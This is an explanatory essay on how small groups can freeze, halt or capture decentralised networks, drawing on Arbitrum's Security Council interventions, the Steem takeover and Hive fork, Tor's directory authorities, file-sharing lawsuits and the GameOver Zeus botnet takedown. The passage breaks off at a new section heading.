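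Most people who replied to the notice supported the decision, arguing that the thief would have moved the money long before ARB holders could finish a vote. One of them, Robby Greenfield, contrasted the council with Aave, whose voting process had been too slow to adjust its lending rules as the crisis spread. Griff Green, a council member quoted by index.vn, said the members had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, ethical and political questions. The council acted about two days after the theft, not "within hours" as Greenfield said, but still far faster than a vote.

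Greenfield also made the main opposing argument, that the council had shown it could act in the name of any account and nothing in the code limits it to acting against thieves. Nine people could use the same power against a political opponent or a business rival. Another participant complained that the council had published no criteria for using the power. Others asked who could request an intervention and whether the authorities had requested this one. Arbitrum said only that the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity.

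The complaint about criteria is slightly overstated. Arbitrum's constitution, a set of written rules that ARB holders adopted, reserves emergency actions for security emergencies, such as a critical flaw that could seriously compromise one of its networks. It also requires the council to explain them afterwards. But in April Arbitrum's software was working correctly, and the weakness was in Kelp's bridge. The council either read "security emergency" broadly enough to include a large theft from someone else's service or went beyond the rule. Either way, the critics were right that there is no published rule for which thefts qualify.

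### A court order on a forum

On 1 May, the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice to Arbitrum's token holders in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on their governance forum. A federal court in Manhattan had authorised him to serve it there. The notice forbade the Arbitrum DAO from moving any property in which North Korea had an interest, including the frozen ether, and warned that disobeying it could be punished as contempt of court.

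Gerstein represented families who had won three judgments against North Korea between 2010 and 2016 and had never received the money. The judgments total more than $877 million before interest, according to Unchained. Investigators had linked the Kelp theft to the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers. On that basis, the families argued that the stolen ether belonged to North Korea and could help pay what it owed them.

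Aave asked the court to lift the notice. It argued that a thief does not own what he steals and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). Aave also warned that nobody would dare to stop a thief if doing so led to "a legal battle", as Gilbert reported for DL News.

The families could not have reached the ether while North Korean hackers had it, because the hackers would have ignored a court in Manhattan. Once the council had moved it to an address under the DAO's control, the court had someone to give orders to, so a network with no administrator became vulnerable in the same way as an ordinary web service.

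ARB holders meanwhile took a preliminary vote on sending the ether to DeFi United, a fund several companies had set up to cover losses from the Kelp theft. About 91% of the voting power, or 182.2 million ARB, was in favour and around 9% abstained, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett modified the notice so that the DAO could hold a binding vote and send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave. index.vn reports that under her order, no one who voted on the transfer or helped carry it out would be found to have violated the notice. In return, Aave agreed to obey the notice as if Gerstein had served it on Aave directly. The families' claim therefore still applied to the ether after the transfer, and Aave might have to give it up.

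The order did not decide who owned the ether. Garnett found that Aave had not adequately explained how keeping the restraint would cause growing losses for its users. She asked both sides for further arguments by 22 May and set another hearing for 5 June, according to index.vn.

### The council acts again

The council used the same method about six months later, after thieves took around $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. On 30 October (UTC), it moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of an account linked to the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Each payment from an account carries a serial number, and the forced payments used up the next numbers, so any payments the thieves had signed in advance became invalid.

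On 5 November, Binance asked ARB holders to return the money. It offered unlimited cover for any legal costs and damages incurred by the foundation, the council's members or Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. By 2 December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, just above the minimum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, and any transfer would come at least 18 days later.

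A second court had become involved, in Abu Dhabi. At a hearing there on 1 December, Binance's lawyer said the Arbitrum Foundation had agreed in principle to a consent order, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) adds that the judge gave other holders of stolen funds six weeks to hand them over. Nobody can freeze bitcoin centrally, so Binance resorted to sending legal notices in Bitcoin transactions, as Thompson (2026) describes in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*.

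Neither court captured the council in the sense used here, because the judges followed public procedures, heard objections and did not take control of the council's keys. But the features that made Arbitrum useful to the courts would also make it useful to someone less scrupulous: the council's members are publicly known, nine of them are enough to act, and they have now shown twice what they can do.

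### The takeover of Steem

Steem was a blockchain for social media, launched in 2016, on which people earned coins for writing and rating posts. Holders of staked coins elected 20 validators, called witnesses, and a 21st place rotated among the runners-up. A hard fork needed the agreement of 17 witnesses. The company that ran the main website, Steemit, had mined many coins in the network's first days and still had about a fifth of the supply. It had promised to spend them on developing Steem and not to vote with them.

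On 14 February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, announced that he had bought the company. The purchase included its coins, and Steem's validators doubted that Sun would keep the old promise. Later that month they introduced a soft fork that stopped the company's accounts from voting or moving their coins. They described this as a temporary precaution.

Sun responded on 2 March. Three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, staked their customers' coins and voted for validators who supported him. Sun was an investor in Poloniex. Within hours, his candidates had taken all 20 elected places and removed the freeze.

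The election rules made such a clean sweep possible. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, with their full stake counting for each one. Suppose one side had 51 coins, the other had 49, and each backed 20 candidates. Each of the larger side's candidates would get 51 votes and each of the smaller side's would get 49, so a narrow majority would win every place. If one voter held that majority, they could choose all the signers, and requiring 17 signatures would be little protection.

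Arbitrum's elections are safer in this respect. Voters fill six of the 12 seats at a time and must divide their tokens among the candidates they support. If an attacker's opponents coordinated perfectly, the attacker would need just over 57% of the votes cast to win four of the six seats and just over 71% to win five. Winning nine seats would therefore take two elections, with just over 71% of the vote in one of them. But an attacker with a simple majority and enough votes for a quorum could skip the council and pass a rule change directly, unless the council used its emergency power to stop it.

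The exchanges risked little by helping, because the coins they voted with belonged to their customers. Buterin described the episode at the time as a kind of bribery, in which exchanges gave customers a convenient service and got their votes in return. Binance said it had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. It and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, but the customers' coins they had staked would take 13 weeks to release in full. Some of the former validators won back their places, and for the next two weeks neither side held the 17 places it needed.

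### Why leaving worked

On 20 March, 18 days after the takeover, Steem's former validators and developers launched a copy called Hive. It had the same software, posts and accounts, and nearly everyone had as many coins on Hive as on Steem. The main exception was the company's stake, which went into a fund for Hive's development. Hive's founders also left out some accounts that had supported the takeover. Many writers and applications moved to Hive, including the popular card game Splinterlands.

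Several conditions made Hive possible. All of Steem's records were public, so the founders could copy them without Sun's permission. People valued Steem mostly for its other users, so the copy was worth having once enough of them moved. The former validators already knew each other and knew how to run the software. Binance and Huobi agreed to give their customers the new coins, which gave Hive a market from the start.

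Omitting Sun's stake was also important, because an ordinary fork would have copied it to Hive, where Sun could have tried another takeover. Sun had won under Steem's voting rules, but he could not make people stay on Steem. Buterin later used Hive as an example of legitimacy, by which he meant that control of a network depends on whom people accept as being in charge.

But the founders' decision was also an override. A small group drew up the list of excluded accounts, and some people on it thought they had done nothing wrong. They could ask Hive's coin holders to restore their balances, but without coins they couldn't vote on the question themselves. The founders had a stronger case for excluding the company's stake, since nobody had to use Hive and the company still had its coins on Steem.

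Some of those who left had their coins on Steem taken. On 20 May, Steem's new validators adopted a hard fork that took 23.6 million coins, worth roughly $5 million, from more than 60 accounts, many belonging to critics of the takeover, and moved them to an account the validators had chosen. An unidentified person with access to that account then sent the coins to another exchange, Bittrex, with a message asking it to return them to their owners.

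Copying would be much harder for Arbitrum's users. They could copy its software and every balance, but the ether behind those balances would stay in the original contract on Ethereum, where the DAO and the council would still control it. A person with 10 ether on Arbitrum would have a balance of 10 ether on the copy with nothing to back it. Dollar coins would have the same problem, because the companies that issue them would redeem only one version. Copying software would not free a captured data centre either, because the chips would stay in the building.

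Arbitrum's users can leave by withdrawing their ether to Ethereum, which normally takes about a week. If ARB holders approve a change that some users dislike, the delay before it takes effect gives those users time to withdraw. The council can take emergency actions without warning, so users might learn of a hostile one only after their money was gone.

### Stopping and redirecting

Steem's validators first used their power to freeze the company's coins, and Sun's validators later used theirs to take other people's coins. This difference determines what someone who captures the power can gain.

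| Power | What a captor could do | What the captor could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse payments from chosen accounts | Punish opponents or demand a ransom | Spend the frozen coins |
| Halt the whole network | Demand a ransom from everyone, or bet on a fall in the coin's price | Change anyone's balance |
| Move coins out of any account | Take the money | Reach coins that people have already withdrawn |
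| Decide who holds these powers | Use all of them, and keep opponents from regaining control | Make people stay |

A wrongful freeze is also easier to correct than a seizure. When Sun's validators lifted the freeze, the company's coins were still in its accounts, whereas the critics who lost coins in May needed someone to send them back.

In the Binance case, companies that could block transfers did most of the freezing. Tether and Circle, which issue coins worth a dollar each, blacklisted stolen balances within an hour, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The thieves still had the coins in their accounts but could not move them. Arbitrum's council instead took the assets out of the account. Sui's validators used both powers, one after the other.

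But the power to stop a network can still be abused, and Steem's original validators gave Sun reason to think they were abusing theirs. They froze his votes, which he could have used to remove them. Whatever they thought of his intentions, they had a personal interest in the result, and many ordinary holders had never agreed that validators could freeze a holder's votes. A group that can freeze assets should not be able to freeze the votes that decide who belongs to it.

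Arbitrum's second freeze raised a milder version of this problem. The council took 74.6 million ARB, voting tokens equal to about half the minimum turnout for a major rule change. Keeping them from a thief was reasonable, because the thief could have used them to influence Arbitrum's votes. But the council also removed a large block of votes from the electorate that chooses its members, without needing anyone's permission.

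A stopping power also has to be separate from any power to rewrite the rules. Suppose Arbitrum gave its council a new contract that could only block an account, and for at most 30 days. This would do little to limit the council if nine members could still replace the contract with one that moved the money. The limit would hold only if changing it required another group's agreement or a long public delay.

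### Do criteria, time limits and votes help?

Forum participants asked Arbitrum to publish the conditions for using the power, say who may request it and require a full report each time. Such rules would make it easier to identify abuse and vote out the members responsible, but they would not prevent it, because nine signatures are enough to use the power even if the signers break the rules. Steemit had also publicly promised not to vote with its coins, but the promise was not kept after the coins changed owners.

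Code can enforce a criterion if a computer can check it. Buterin suggested in 2022 that mature networks of Arbitrum's type should let a council intervene only when the software can show that something has gone wrong, for instance when two independent programs disagree about the result of the same transaction. Under this rule, the council could have fixed many serious bugs but could not have acted against the Kelp thief. Software can't tell a stolen coin from an honestly earned one, so people have to judge which coins were stolen if a network is to recover them.

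Time limits work well for a freeze. If a freeze expires after 30 days unless nine members renew it, the members have to justify it again, and a wrongly frozen account holder gets the money back if the members do nothing. But a thief also gets it back if the members miss the deadline. Time limits are much less useful for a power to move money. Arbitrum's altered inbox existed for only one transaction, which protected it from outsiders, but that was enough time to empty the account. The limit also did not stop the council from making the same alteration again in October.

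A waiting period before money moves is more useful. A vote on Arbitrum takes seven weeks, which would let almost any thief escape but is a reasonable delay once the money is frozen. In both cases the delay gave courts and rival claimants time to object. A network could therefore let a few people stop a payment quickly, but require many people to decide, after a long public wait, where the money goes.

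Arbitrum followed roughly this sequence, but its code does not require it to. Nobody has a private key for the address that holds the frozen assets, so releasing them means altering the inbox again. 品傳媒 reports that Binance's proposal would do this. The council says only a vote by ARB holders can move the assets, but nine council signatures, the number used to freeze them, could also release them. ARB holders are relying on the council's restraint and on its members knowing that everyone would see what they had done.

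Later votes also don't let token holders make the hardest decision, which is whether to seize the money. By the time ARB holders voted on whether to give the Kelp money to a recovery fund, the council had already taken it from the thief. Almost anyone would rather the victims have the money than the thief, so the 91% majority is only weak evidence that voters approved of the method or would want the council to use it again.

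Votes can be captured as well. At ARB's price on 5 November, 150 million tokens cost about $23 million, while the assets awaiting the Binance vote were worth about $30 million. Buying the result would not be simple, because purchases on that scale would push up the price, other holders could vote against the buyer, and the council could intervene. But the sums are close enough to be worrying, and an exchange could vote with its customers' tokens instead of buying its own, as three exchanges did on Steem.

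## Could Tor be switched off?

Tor has no coins to take, but like Arbitrum it depends on a small, publicly known group. Eight servers (nine until November 2026) sign the list of machines that make up the network. If enough of them stopped signing it for a little over a day, ordinary Tor software would stop connecting, even though more than 9,000 volunteer-run machines would still be running.

### Three relays and a shared list

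When someone visits a website directly, the site sees their internet address, and their internet provider sees which site they are visiting. Tor keeps any single machine on the route from learning both. Tor Project's *Tor specifications*, published by the non-profit that develops the software, explains how. Suppose Maya wants to read a news site:

1. Maya's software picks three relays, which are nodes that pass on other people's traffic. It agrees on a separate encryption key with each one and wraps her request in three layers of encryption.
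2. The first relay removes one layer and passes the request on. It knows Maya's address but not which site she wants.
3. The second relay removes another layer. It knows only the relays on either side of it.
4. The third relay removes the last layer and contacts the news site. It knows the site but not Maya.

This protection fails if one party runs all three relays, so anyone who could control Maya's list of relays could spy on her. Everyone also needs to use the same list, because a person with an unusual list would stand out.

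The list comes from servers called directory authorities, whose addresses and keys are built into Tor's software. Every hour, each authority sends the others a vote listing the relays it has found to be working. The authorities combine the votes and sign the result. A relay appears on the list only if a majority of authorities vote for it, and users' software accepts the list only if more than half of the authorities have signed it. Many relays keep copies of the list, so most users rarely contact an authority.

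### A day's grace

Each list is an expiring permission of the kind described earlier, and Tor Project's *Client operation* sets out how long it lasts. If five of the nine authorities had stopped signing just after producing a list for 1:00 on a Monday, events would have run as follows:

1. At 2:00 a new list is due. The four remaining authorities can still vote, but they cannot supply five signatures.
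2. Between 2:45 and 3:50, each user's software looks for a newer list at a randomly chosen moment. It finds none and keeps trying.
3. At 4:00 the old list expires. The software goes on using it anyway, because it accepts a list that expired less than 24 hours ago.
4. At 4:00 on Tuesday the software discards the list and opens no new connections. The relays still work, but users' programs no longer have a list from which to choose them.

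Mike Perry, a Tor developer, warned that at this point "the entire Tor network will cease to function". Every user's software would also request a new list from the authorities at the same time, which could overload them as they tried to recover. In *Increase Acceptable Consensus Age* (Perry, 2012), he wrote that Tor had already had close calls, and that its operators had been lucky to gather a majority within a day. He doubted they could do so over Christmas or Easter.

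Perry proposed extending the grace period to three days, but a dishonest server could then feed people an outdated list for longer to influence which relays they used. The proposal is still marked as needing revision, and the limit is still 24 hours.

A halt need not be permanent. Users can change the list of authorities in their software, although the Tor Project's *Outline* discourages this because it would divide users into distinguishable groups. Developers could also publish a version with new authorities. The old authorities could then keep Tor down only until enough people had installed the replacement, much as Steem's users escaped Sun's control by moving to Hive.

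### Eight authorities and five signatures

Developers removed one authority this way on 13 November 2026, when they took out the keys of a server called bastet because of a "potential compromise", according to the *tor daemon Changelog*, a guide for people who run relays. They said bastet could return later with new keys. Three days later, the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) showed eight authorities voting and 9,414 relays running.

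More than half of eight is still five, so bastet's removal made Tor slightly easier to stop but no easier to take over:

| What authorities acting together could do | Number needed out of nine | Number needed out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new lists by staying silent | 5 | 4 |
| Sign a list of their own choosing | 5 | 5 |
| Make a new feature compulsory for everyone's software | 6 | 6 |

As under any bare majority rule, the list is easy to split into conflicting versions, because two groups of five drawn from nine authorities may share only one member. Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* that a single compromised authority could produce a validly signed list containing malicious relays and trick a chosen user into accepting it. They built a monitor to detect such lists and proposed a new voting procedure to prevent them.

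### The seizure that did not happen

On 19 December 2014, the Tor Project warned that someone might try to disable the network within days by seizing directory authorities. Roger Dingledine, a co-founder of Tor who uses the name arma, wrote the warning, *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network* (arma, 2014). He withheld details to protect the source, but said he knew little more anyway. Commenters guessed that the FBI was investigating the recent hack of Sony Pictures, but Dingledine could not confirm this.

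He was puzzled about the motive, because the directory authorities do not know what any user is doing, so seizing them would not help police trace someone's past activity. A seizure could disrupt the network, and in the worst case someone who extracted five valid signing keys could create a false network and try to lure users onto it.

Tor had some protection against this. Each authority has a long-term key, which its operator keeps offline or encrypted, and a signing key that lasts three to 12 months. A thief who took the server might get only the signing key, and Dingledine hoped recent changes would make even that difficult. If police seized one server, developers would probably release a version of Tor that no longer trusted it.

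No seizure followed, and *Tor Weekly News* reported that the network had worked normally through 31 December (Harmony, 2014). Someone had twice created large numbers of new relays, but the directory authorities quickly rejected them, and there was no sign that they were linked to the warning. Nobody has established whether a plan to seize the servers ever existed, so the episode is little evidence of how well Tor would have withstood a seizure.

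### The overload of January 2021

Tor's authorities failed to produce new lists for several hours on 10 January 2021, when too much traffic overloaded them. Most users noticed nothing, because their software could keep using the previous list for a day after it expired. But people couldn't use the newest type of onion service, a website that can be reached only through Tor and hides its own location as well as its visitors'. Dingledine (2021), in *v3 onion services unusable for a few hours today*, traced this to a bug that made the onion service software require an unexpired list. Developers soon fixed the bug, but both the site and its visitors had to install the new version.

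A second disruption began on 27 January and lasted 30 and a half hours, according to the Tor Project's *Disruption of v3 onion services and consensus building* (2021). A list can be used for only 27 hours after it takes effect, including the grace period. The authorities therefore probably produced some lists during the disruption, or ordinary browsing would have failed too.

The overload may not have been deliberate. Later research describes it as an attack, but at the time James (2021) asked in *DirAuth usage and 503 try again later* whether an unofficial Tor program called torpy had caused it. When torpy had no saved list, it downloaded one directly from the authorities instead of using one of the many copies elsewhere. With enough users, a program designed this way could overload the authorities without anyone intending it.

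### Stopping Tor for $53.28 a month

A deliberate attack could be very cheap. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* that someone could prevent every new list for $53.28 a month by flooding five of the nine authorities with junk traffic. The attack would work because the authorities vote on a fixed timetable. If too many votes are late, there is no new list that hour, even if every server recovers minutes later.

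The researchers tested this only on a private, simulated copy of Tor with nine authorities. When they restricted five authorities' connections to imitate an attack, the vote failed. Their price estimate relies on an earlier study of what criminals charge for such attacks and on one report of an authority's connection speed, so faster connections or better filtering would raise the price.

The paper also says that Tor becomes unavailable after three hours without a new list. That was true of the onion services that failed in 2021, but Tor's specification lets users keep using the old list for another 24 hours. An attacker would have to stop the vote every hour for more than a day, during which the operators could add capacity, block the traffic or change their servers' addresses. The price of $53.28 therefore assumes that nobody resists the attack, though it is still very low for a network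 with more than 2 million daily users.

Luo and colleagues proposed a voting procedure that would wait out a short attack and produce a list once enough authorities could communicate again. In tests, their prototype worked over connections too slow for the current procedure, and it added only seconds to a process that takes ten minutes. But the new procedure would tolerate only two faulty authorities, down from four, for the same reason that voting blockchains tolerate less than a third. Tor's own authorities could then halt it more easily, because three of them could stop new lists by staying silent.

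The researchers reported the problem to the Tor Project on 30 December 2024 and had received no direct reply by the time they published. According to a Tor document from around that time, Arti, a rewrite of Tor in a newer programming language, would deal with the remaining weaknesses of this kind. The researchers objected that Arti had no directory authority software and that none was planned.

That has changed. *Arti 2.0.0 released* (wesleyac, 2026) announced work on such software in February 2026. According to *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf, 2026), the software needed "network integration soon" by June. But new software that kept the old timetable would have the same weakness. In October 2026 the authorities were still running the older program. An update that month added limits on excessive requests for directory information, but these mainly protect ordinary relays.

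### Expelling relays and old software

The directory authorities can remove individual relays, so they rarely have to consider stopping the whole network. If a majority of them leave a relay off the list, users' software will not choose it. Its owner can keep the machine switched on, but it will get no ordinary traffic.

They use this power against relays that spy on traffic or alter it. When a case is unclear, the operators may have to rely on clues such as the relay owner's behaviour or the history of its hosting company. Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* calls it a "judgment call" whether a relay does more good than harm. The operators are supposed to explain their choices to each other in full, but they keep some detection methods secret so that attackers cannot evade them. A wrongly expelled volunteer may therefore never see the evidence against them.

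They also expel relays with outdated software. In October 2019, a notice on the tor-relays mailing list, *these ~790 tor relays will be removed from the network* (2019), gave the owners of about 790 relays a week to upgrade. In September 2026, the authorities began rejecting every relay on version 0.4.8 or older. Developers had announced the change in June and invited objections. They wanted to drop obsolete data from the lists to save users bandwidth and make the new authority software easier to write.

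On 28 October 2026, the authorities' new software made certain features compulsory for users as well. Some older programs shut down when they received the next list. Others could not read the new data and repeatedly requested it from the same servers, causing a rush of traffic. A week later, developers withdrew the requirement in an emergency update to the authorities' software.

The Tor Project did this to retire old software, not to override the whole network. But it revealed a faster way to stop Tor than the authorities going silent. Two thirds of the authorities can make a feature compulsory, according to the Tor Project's *Vote and consensus status document formats*. If six of them required a feature that no existing version had, users' programs would presumably shut down within hours, as soon as they downloaded the new list. The authorities' operators would have to alter their own software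 first, because the requirements are written into its code.

### Blocking Tor inside one country

A government does not need to control the authorities to block its own residents from Tor, because the list of relays is public and a national firewall can block every address on it. China has done this for years. Tor once had 30,000 users in China, but by early 2014 the number connecting directly rarely exceeded 3,000, as Ensafi, Winter and colleagues (2014) reported in *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall*. Some connections still got through in every part of the country, and one Chinese network seemed to have unfiltered access to parts of Tor.

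The 3,000 figure leaves out people who used bridges, which are relays that aren't on the public list. The Tor Project gives out their addresses in other ways, so a censor has to find them one at a time. Some countries also inspect traffic for patterns typical of Tor. Add-on programs called pluggable transports disguise Tor traffic, and a newer kind of bridge called WebTunnel is designed for heavily censored places. Censors can still discover bridges, and developers can issue new ones.

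A firewall in China can block Tor only for users there, and a bridge may get them past it. If Tor's directory authorities stopped signing the list of relays, users everywhere would lose access. A bridge would not help, because Tor's software would still need a current list to choose the other relays.

### Why nobody has used the off switch

There is no public record of the authorities agreeing to shut Tor down, but nobody seems to have formally asked them to, so their restraint is largely untested. Still, several features of the group make a shutdown unlikely.

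The operators are people and organisations that want Tor to exist. Dingledine's contact address appears on one authority. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, hosts another, and a co-founder of a Swedish group that supports Tor runs a third. When Karsten Loesing gave up an authority in 2011, he handed its keys to Sebastian Hahn, who is still listed as its operator. The group chooses its own members, and Tor's policy is to pick established, trusted people in internet security and privacy. Only a small minority may work for the Tor Project or sit on its board, so the organisation cannot simply order a shutdown.

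The servers' locations also make Tor harder to switch off. In October 2026 the nine voting servers were in six countries, according to Nothing to Hide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026): three in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in the Netherlands, Canada, Sweden and Austria. Without bastet, eight servers remain, two of them in the United States. No single country has the four servers needed to stop new lists, but the United States and Germany together do. Five of the eight are in the European Union, so a coordinated European operation could stop Tor, and could sign a false list if it also obtained the keys.

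Dingledine called capturing the authorities a "hugely expensive attack". He said a government would lose political capital and goodwill, because diplomats, banks, journalists and police officers use Tor too. He also expected the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, to fight such a seizure in court. A government worried about its own residents using Tor can block it at home much more easily.

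The operators of Tor's directory authorities also have little to gain from a halt. Halting a blockchain can trap stolen coins, but stopping Tor would cut off millions of users without identifying any criminals. The operators can remove a misbehaving relay without stopping the others. If they shut down the whole network without a reason that users accepted, developers could replace them.

The Tor Project's *authority policy*, an early set of rules for operators, required them to promise not to censor or attack the network, and to resist any demand to tamper with their servers, even a legal one. An operator who could not resist such a demand successfully had to shut the server down and tell the Tor Project. If four of today's operators were in that position at once and followed that rule, Tor would stop producing new lists, even though none of them had wanted to stop it.

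## What have governments managed to stop, and how?

For 25 years, governments and courts have looked for parts of other networks that, like Tor's directory authorities, are both essential and within reach. They have closed companies, taken over criminals' networks, driven out bitcoin miners and put a computer program on a sanctions list. The results depended on whether they targeted machines, operators, users or code.

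### File sharing after Napster

Napster, which opened in 1999, stored no music. Songs travelled directly between users' computers, but the company kept the only index of who had which song. Record companies sued in December 1999. In February 2001 a US appeals court held that Napster had to block songs that the record companies identified, and in July the company took the service offline to install better filters. Without the index, users still had their own music but could not find anyone else's. Napster said the new filters caught more than 99% of the listed songs, but the trial judge wanted all of them caught, and the original service never reopened.

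LimeWire ran on Gnutella, a network with no central index, in which each computer relayed searches to its neighbours. The record companies therefore sued the firm that published the program. In October 2010 Judge Kimba Wood, who had already found that the firm encouraged copyright infringement, ordered it to disable searching and sharing. The firm could do this because its latest versions contained a remote off switch. Older versions kept working, and so did FrostWire, a rival program built from LimeWire's published code. The market researcher NPD found that, among Americans who used file-sharing software for music, the share using LimeWire fell from 56% to 32% within a quarter, while the share using FrostWire rose from 10% to 21%.

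BitTorrent had even less for courts to act against. Bram Cohen released it in 2001 for moving large files, and left others to catalogue what was available. Someone who wants a film gets a small description of the file from a website, and the software then collects the pieces from other users. It originally found those users through a server called a tracker, which kept a list of them. Since 2005, users' computers have been able to keep that list among themselves, so a download can continue without a tracker.

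The websites are easy to copy. In 2012 someone fit links to about 1.6 million downloads from The Pirate Bay, the best-known site, into a 90-megabyte file. Swedish police raided the site in 2006, and it was back within three days. After another raid in December 2014, it stayed offline for more than seven weeks. US authorities closed KickassTorrents, then the most popular site, in 2016. BitTorrent kept working throughout because none of these sites ran it.

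Attacking the catalogues still had some effect. Brett Danaher and colleagues tracked British internet users after courts ordered providers to block pirate sites. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 mostly sent people to other pirate sites. Blocking 53 sites at once in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%, because replacing dozens of sites takes more effort than some people will make.

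The record companies also sued more than 30,000 American users between 2003 and 2008. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of that year, though some may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. File sharing was still widespread when the companies gave up the campaign in 2008.

### Eleven criminal networks

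A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Early botnets received commands from a central server, so seizing that server disabled the botnet. Some criminals responded by having the infected computers pass commands to each other.

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: P2PWNED*, examined all eleven peer-to-peer botnets that they found active in November 2012. The botnets belonged to four families:

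| Family | Botnets | Internet addresses seen in 24 hours | Resistance to disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2 | About 1,008,000 | Very high, because machines favoured neighbours that had behaved correctly in the past |
| ZeroAccess | 7 | About 1,404,000 in four newer botnets; about 48,000 in three older ones, by a less complete method | Fairly low |
| Zeus | 1 | About 193,000 | High, because machines had a backup way to reach their operators |
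| Kelihos | 1 | About 15,000, by the less complete method | Low; researchers had already disabled two earlier versions |

These sizes are rough. Researchers found 22,351 addresses in the larger Sality botnet by asking each infected machine for a list of its neighbours, but this method misses machines that can't be contacted from outside. When they instead added their own computer to the botnet and waited for infected machines to contact it, they counted 912,090. Counting addresses can also exaggerate a botnet's size, because a laptop may use several in a day. The 193,000 Zeus addresses, for example, belonged to roughly 140,000 machines.

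Rossow and colleagues found that every botnet they studied was open to at least one kind of disruption. They tested their methods on a small scale and did not take down a whole botnet, so the last column is partly a prediction. They also found that a botnet's age is a poor indicator of how hard it is to disrupt. ZeroAccess was fairly simple to disrupt but had lasted since 2009, perhaps because nobody had seriously tried to stop it.

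All eleven botnets were still centralized in one respect: infected machines ran only commands that carried their operators' digital signature. This kept researchers from ordering the machines to remove the malware, but it also meant that machines cut off from the operators could do nothing new.

### Three failures against GameOver Zeus

The Zeus botnet in the study, better known as GameOver Zeus, stole banking passwords. It appeared in September 2011 and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The department charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run it.

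In March 2012 Microsoft used court orders to seize the web addresses through which criminals controlled dozens of older Zeus botnets. A security company's report, quoted by the news site Krebs on Security (2014), found that the seizures had no effect on the peer-to-peer version. They may even have helped the criminals, since Graff writes in *Chasing the Phantom* that they showed Bogachev how much investigators knew, and he refined his methods. Bogachev also easily fought off an attempt by three European researchers that spring.

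Another group, including Tillmann Werner and Brett Stone-Gross, spent a year preparing an attack for January 2013. They redirected infected machines to their own server and, at the peak, controlled 99% of the network. But a small number of machines were still connected to Bogachev's servers through a second layer of control that the researchers had missed. In the second week, he sent out a software update and regained control of the whole network.

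As a fallback, an infected machine that lost contact with the others would try 1,000 web addresses from a list that changed every week. The operators needed to register only one of them to regain control, so anyone trying to take over the botnet had to deal with all 1,000 every week. The addresses used six different endings, including Russia's .ru. One participant in the later operation told Krebs on Security that attacks which ignored this fallback were "pointless".

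### Twelve countries at once

The operation that worked took more than a year to plan. Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*, described the order of events:

1. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk.
2. On 19 May, US prosecutors obtained sealed criminal charges against Bogachev.
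3. On 28 May, a US court authorised investigators to redirect infected computers to a substitute server.
4. On 30 May, police began seizing servers in Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Over the same weekend, investigators cut the operators off from the infected machines.

Caldwell said the seizures alone would not have been enough, because the criminals could quickly set up servers elsewhere. The 2013 attempt had shown that redirection alone would be fragile too. Investigators had to close every channel before Bogachev could use one to repair the others.

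This is why the operation needed so many participants. The Justice Department listed police from 11 countries besides the United States, but none from Russia, along with 15 companies and security groups. Two of the companies, Neustar and Afilias, ran the registries for .biz and .info, which were among the six endings. Internet providers gave investigators control of machines that relayed the criminals' orders.

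The investigators put their own computers into the network and got the infected machines to trust them and ignore the criminals' machines. In Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’*, Werner said this turned a distributed network "back into a centralized one". It took fewer than ten well-placed machines. Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent in charge, said Bogachev noticed within an hour and fought for control, but lost after four or five hours. Two participants who spoke anonymously to Krebs on Security a week later gave a different account, and one was surprised that the criminals had not fought back. But Caldwell also mentioned countermeasures over the weekend, so Peterson's version is more likely.

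### Did the takeover last?

In July 2014, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active machines in the original Gameover Zeus botnet were contacting only the substitute server. Cleaning the machines took much longer. The number infected had fallen by 31% by that July, and Motherboard reported that it fell from about 300,000 to about 30,000 after more than a year. The court order let the FBI record the machines' addresses, but investigators did not touch their contents, so owners had to remove the software themselves or get help.

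The criminals were free to start again. Krebs on Security reported that on 10 July 2014 a security firm spotted a new version of Gameover Zeus that shared about 90% of the old code. It had no peer-to-peer network, and the criminals remained locked out of the old botnet. Researchers counted 12,353 addresses infected with the new version over three weeks in July, according to Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet*. The new botnet was growing but was a small fraction of the original's size. Nobody has arrested Bogachev, and the United States later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest.

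### China expels the miners

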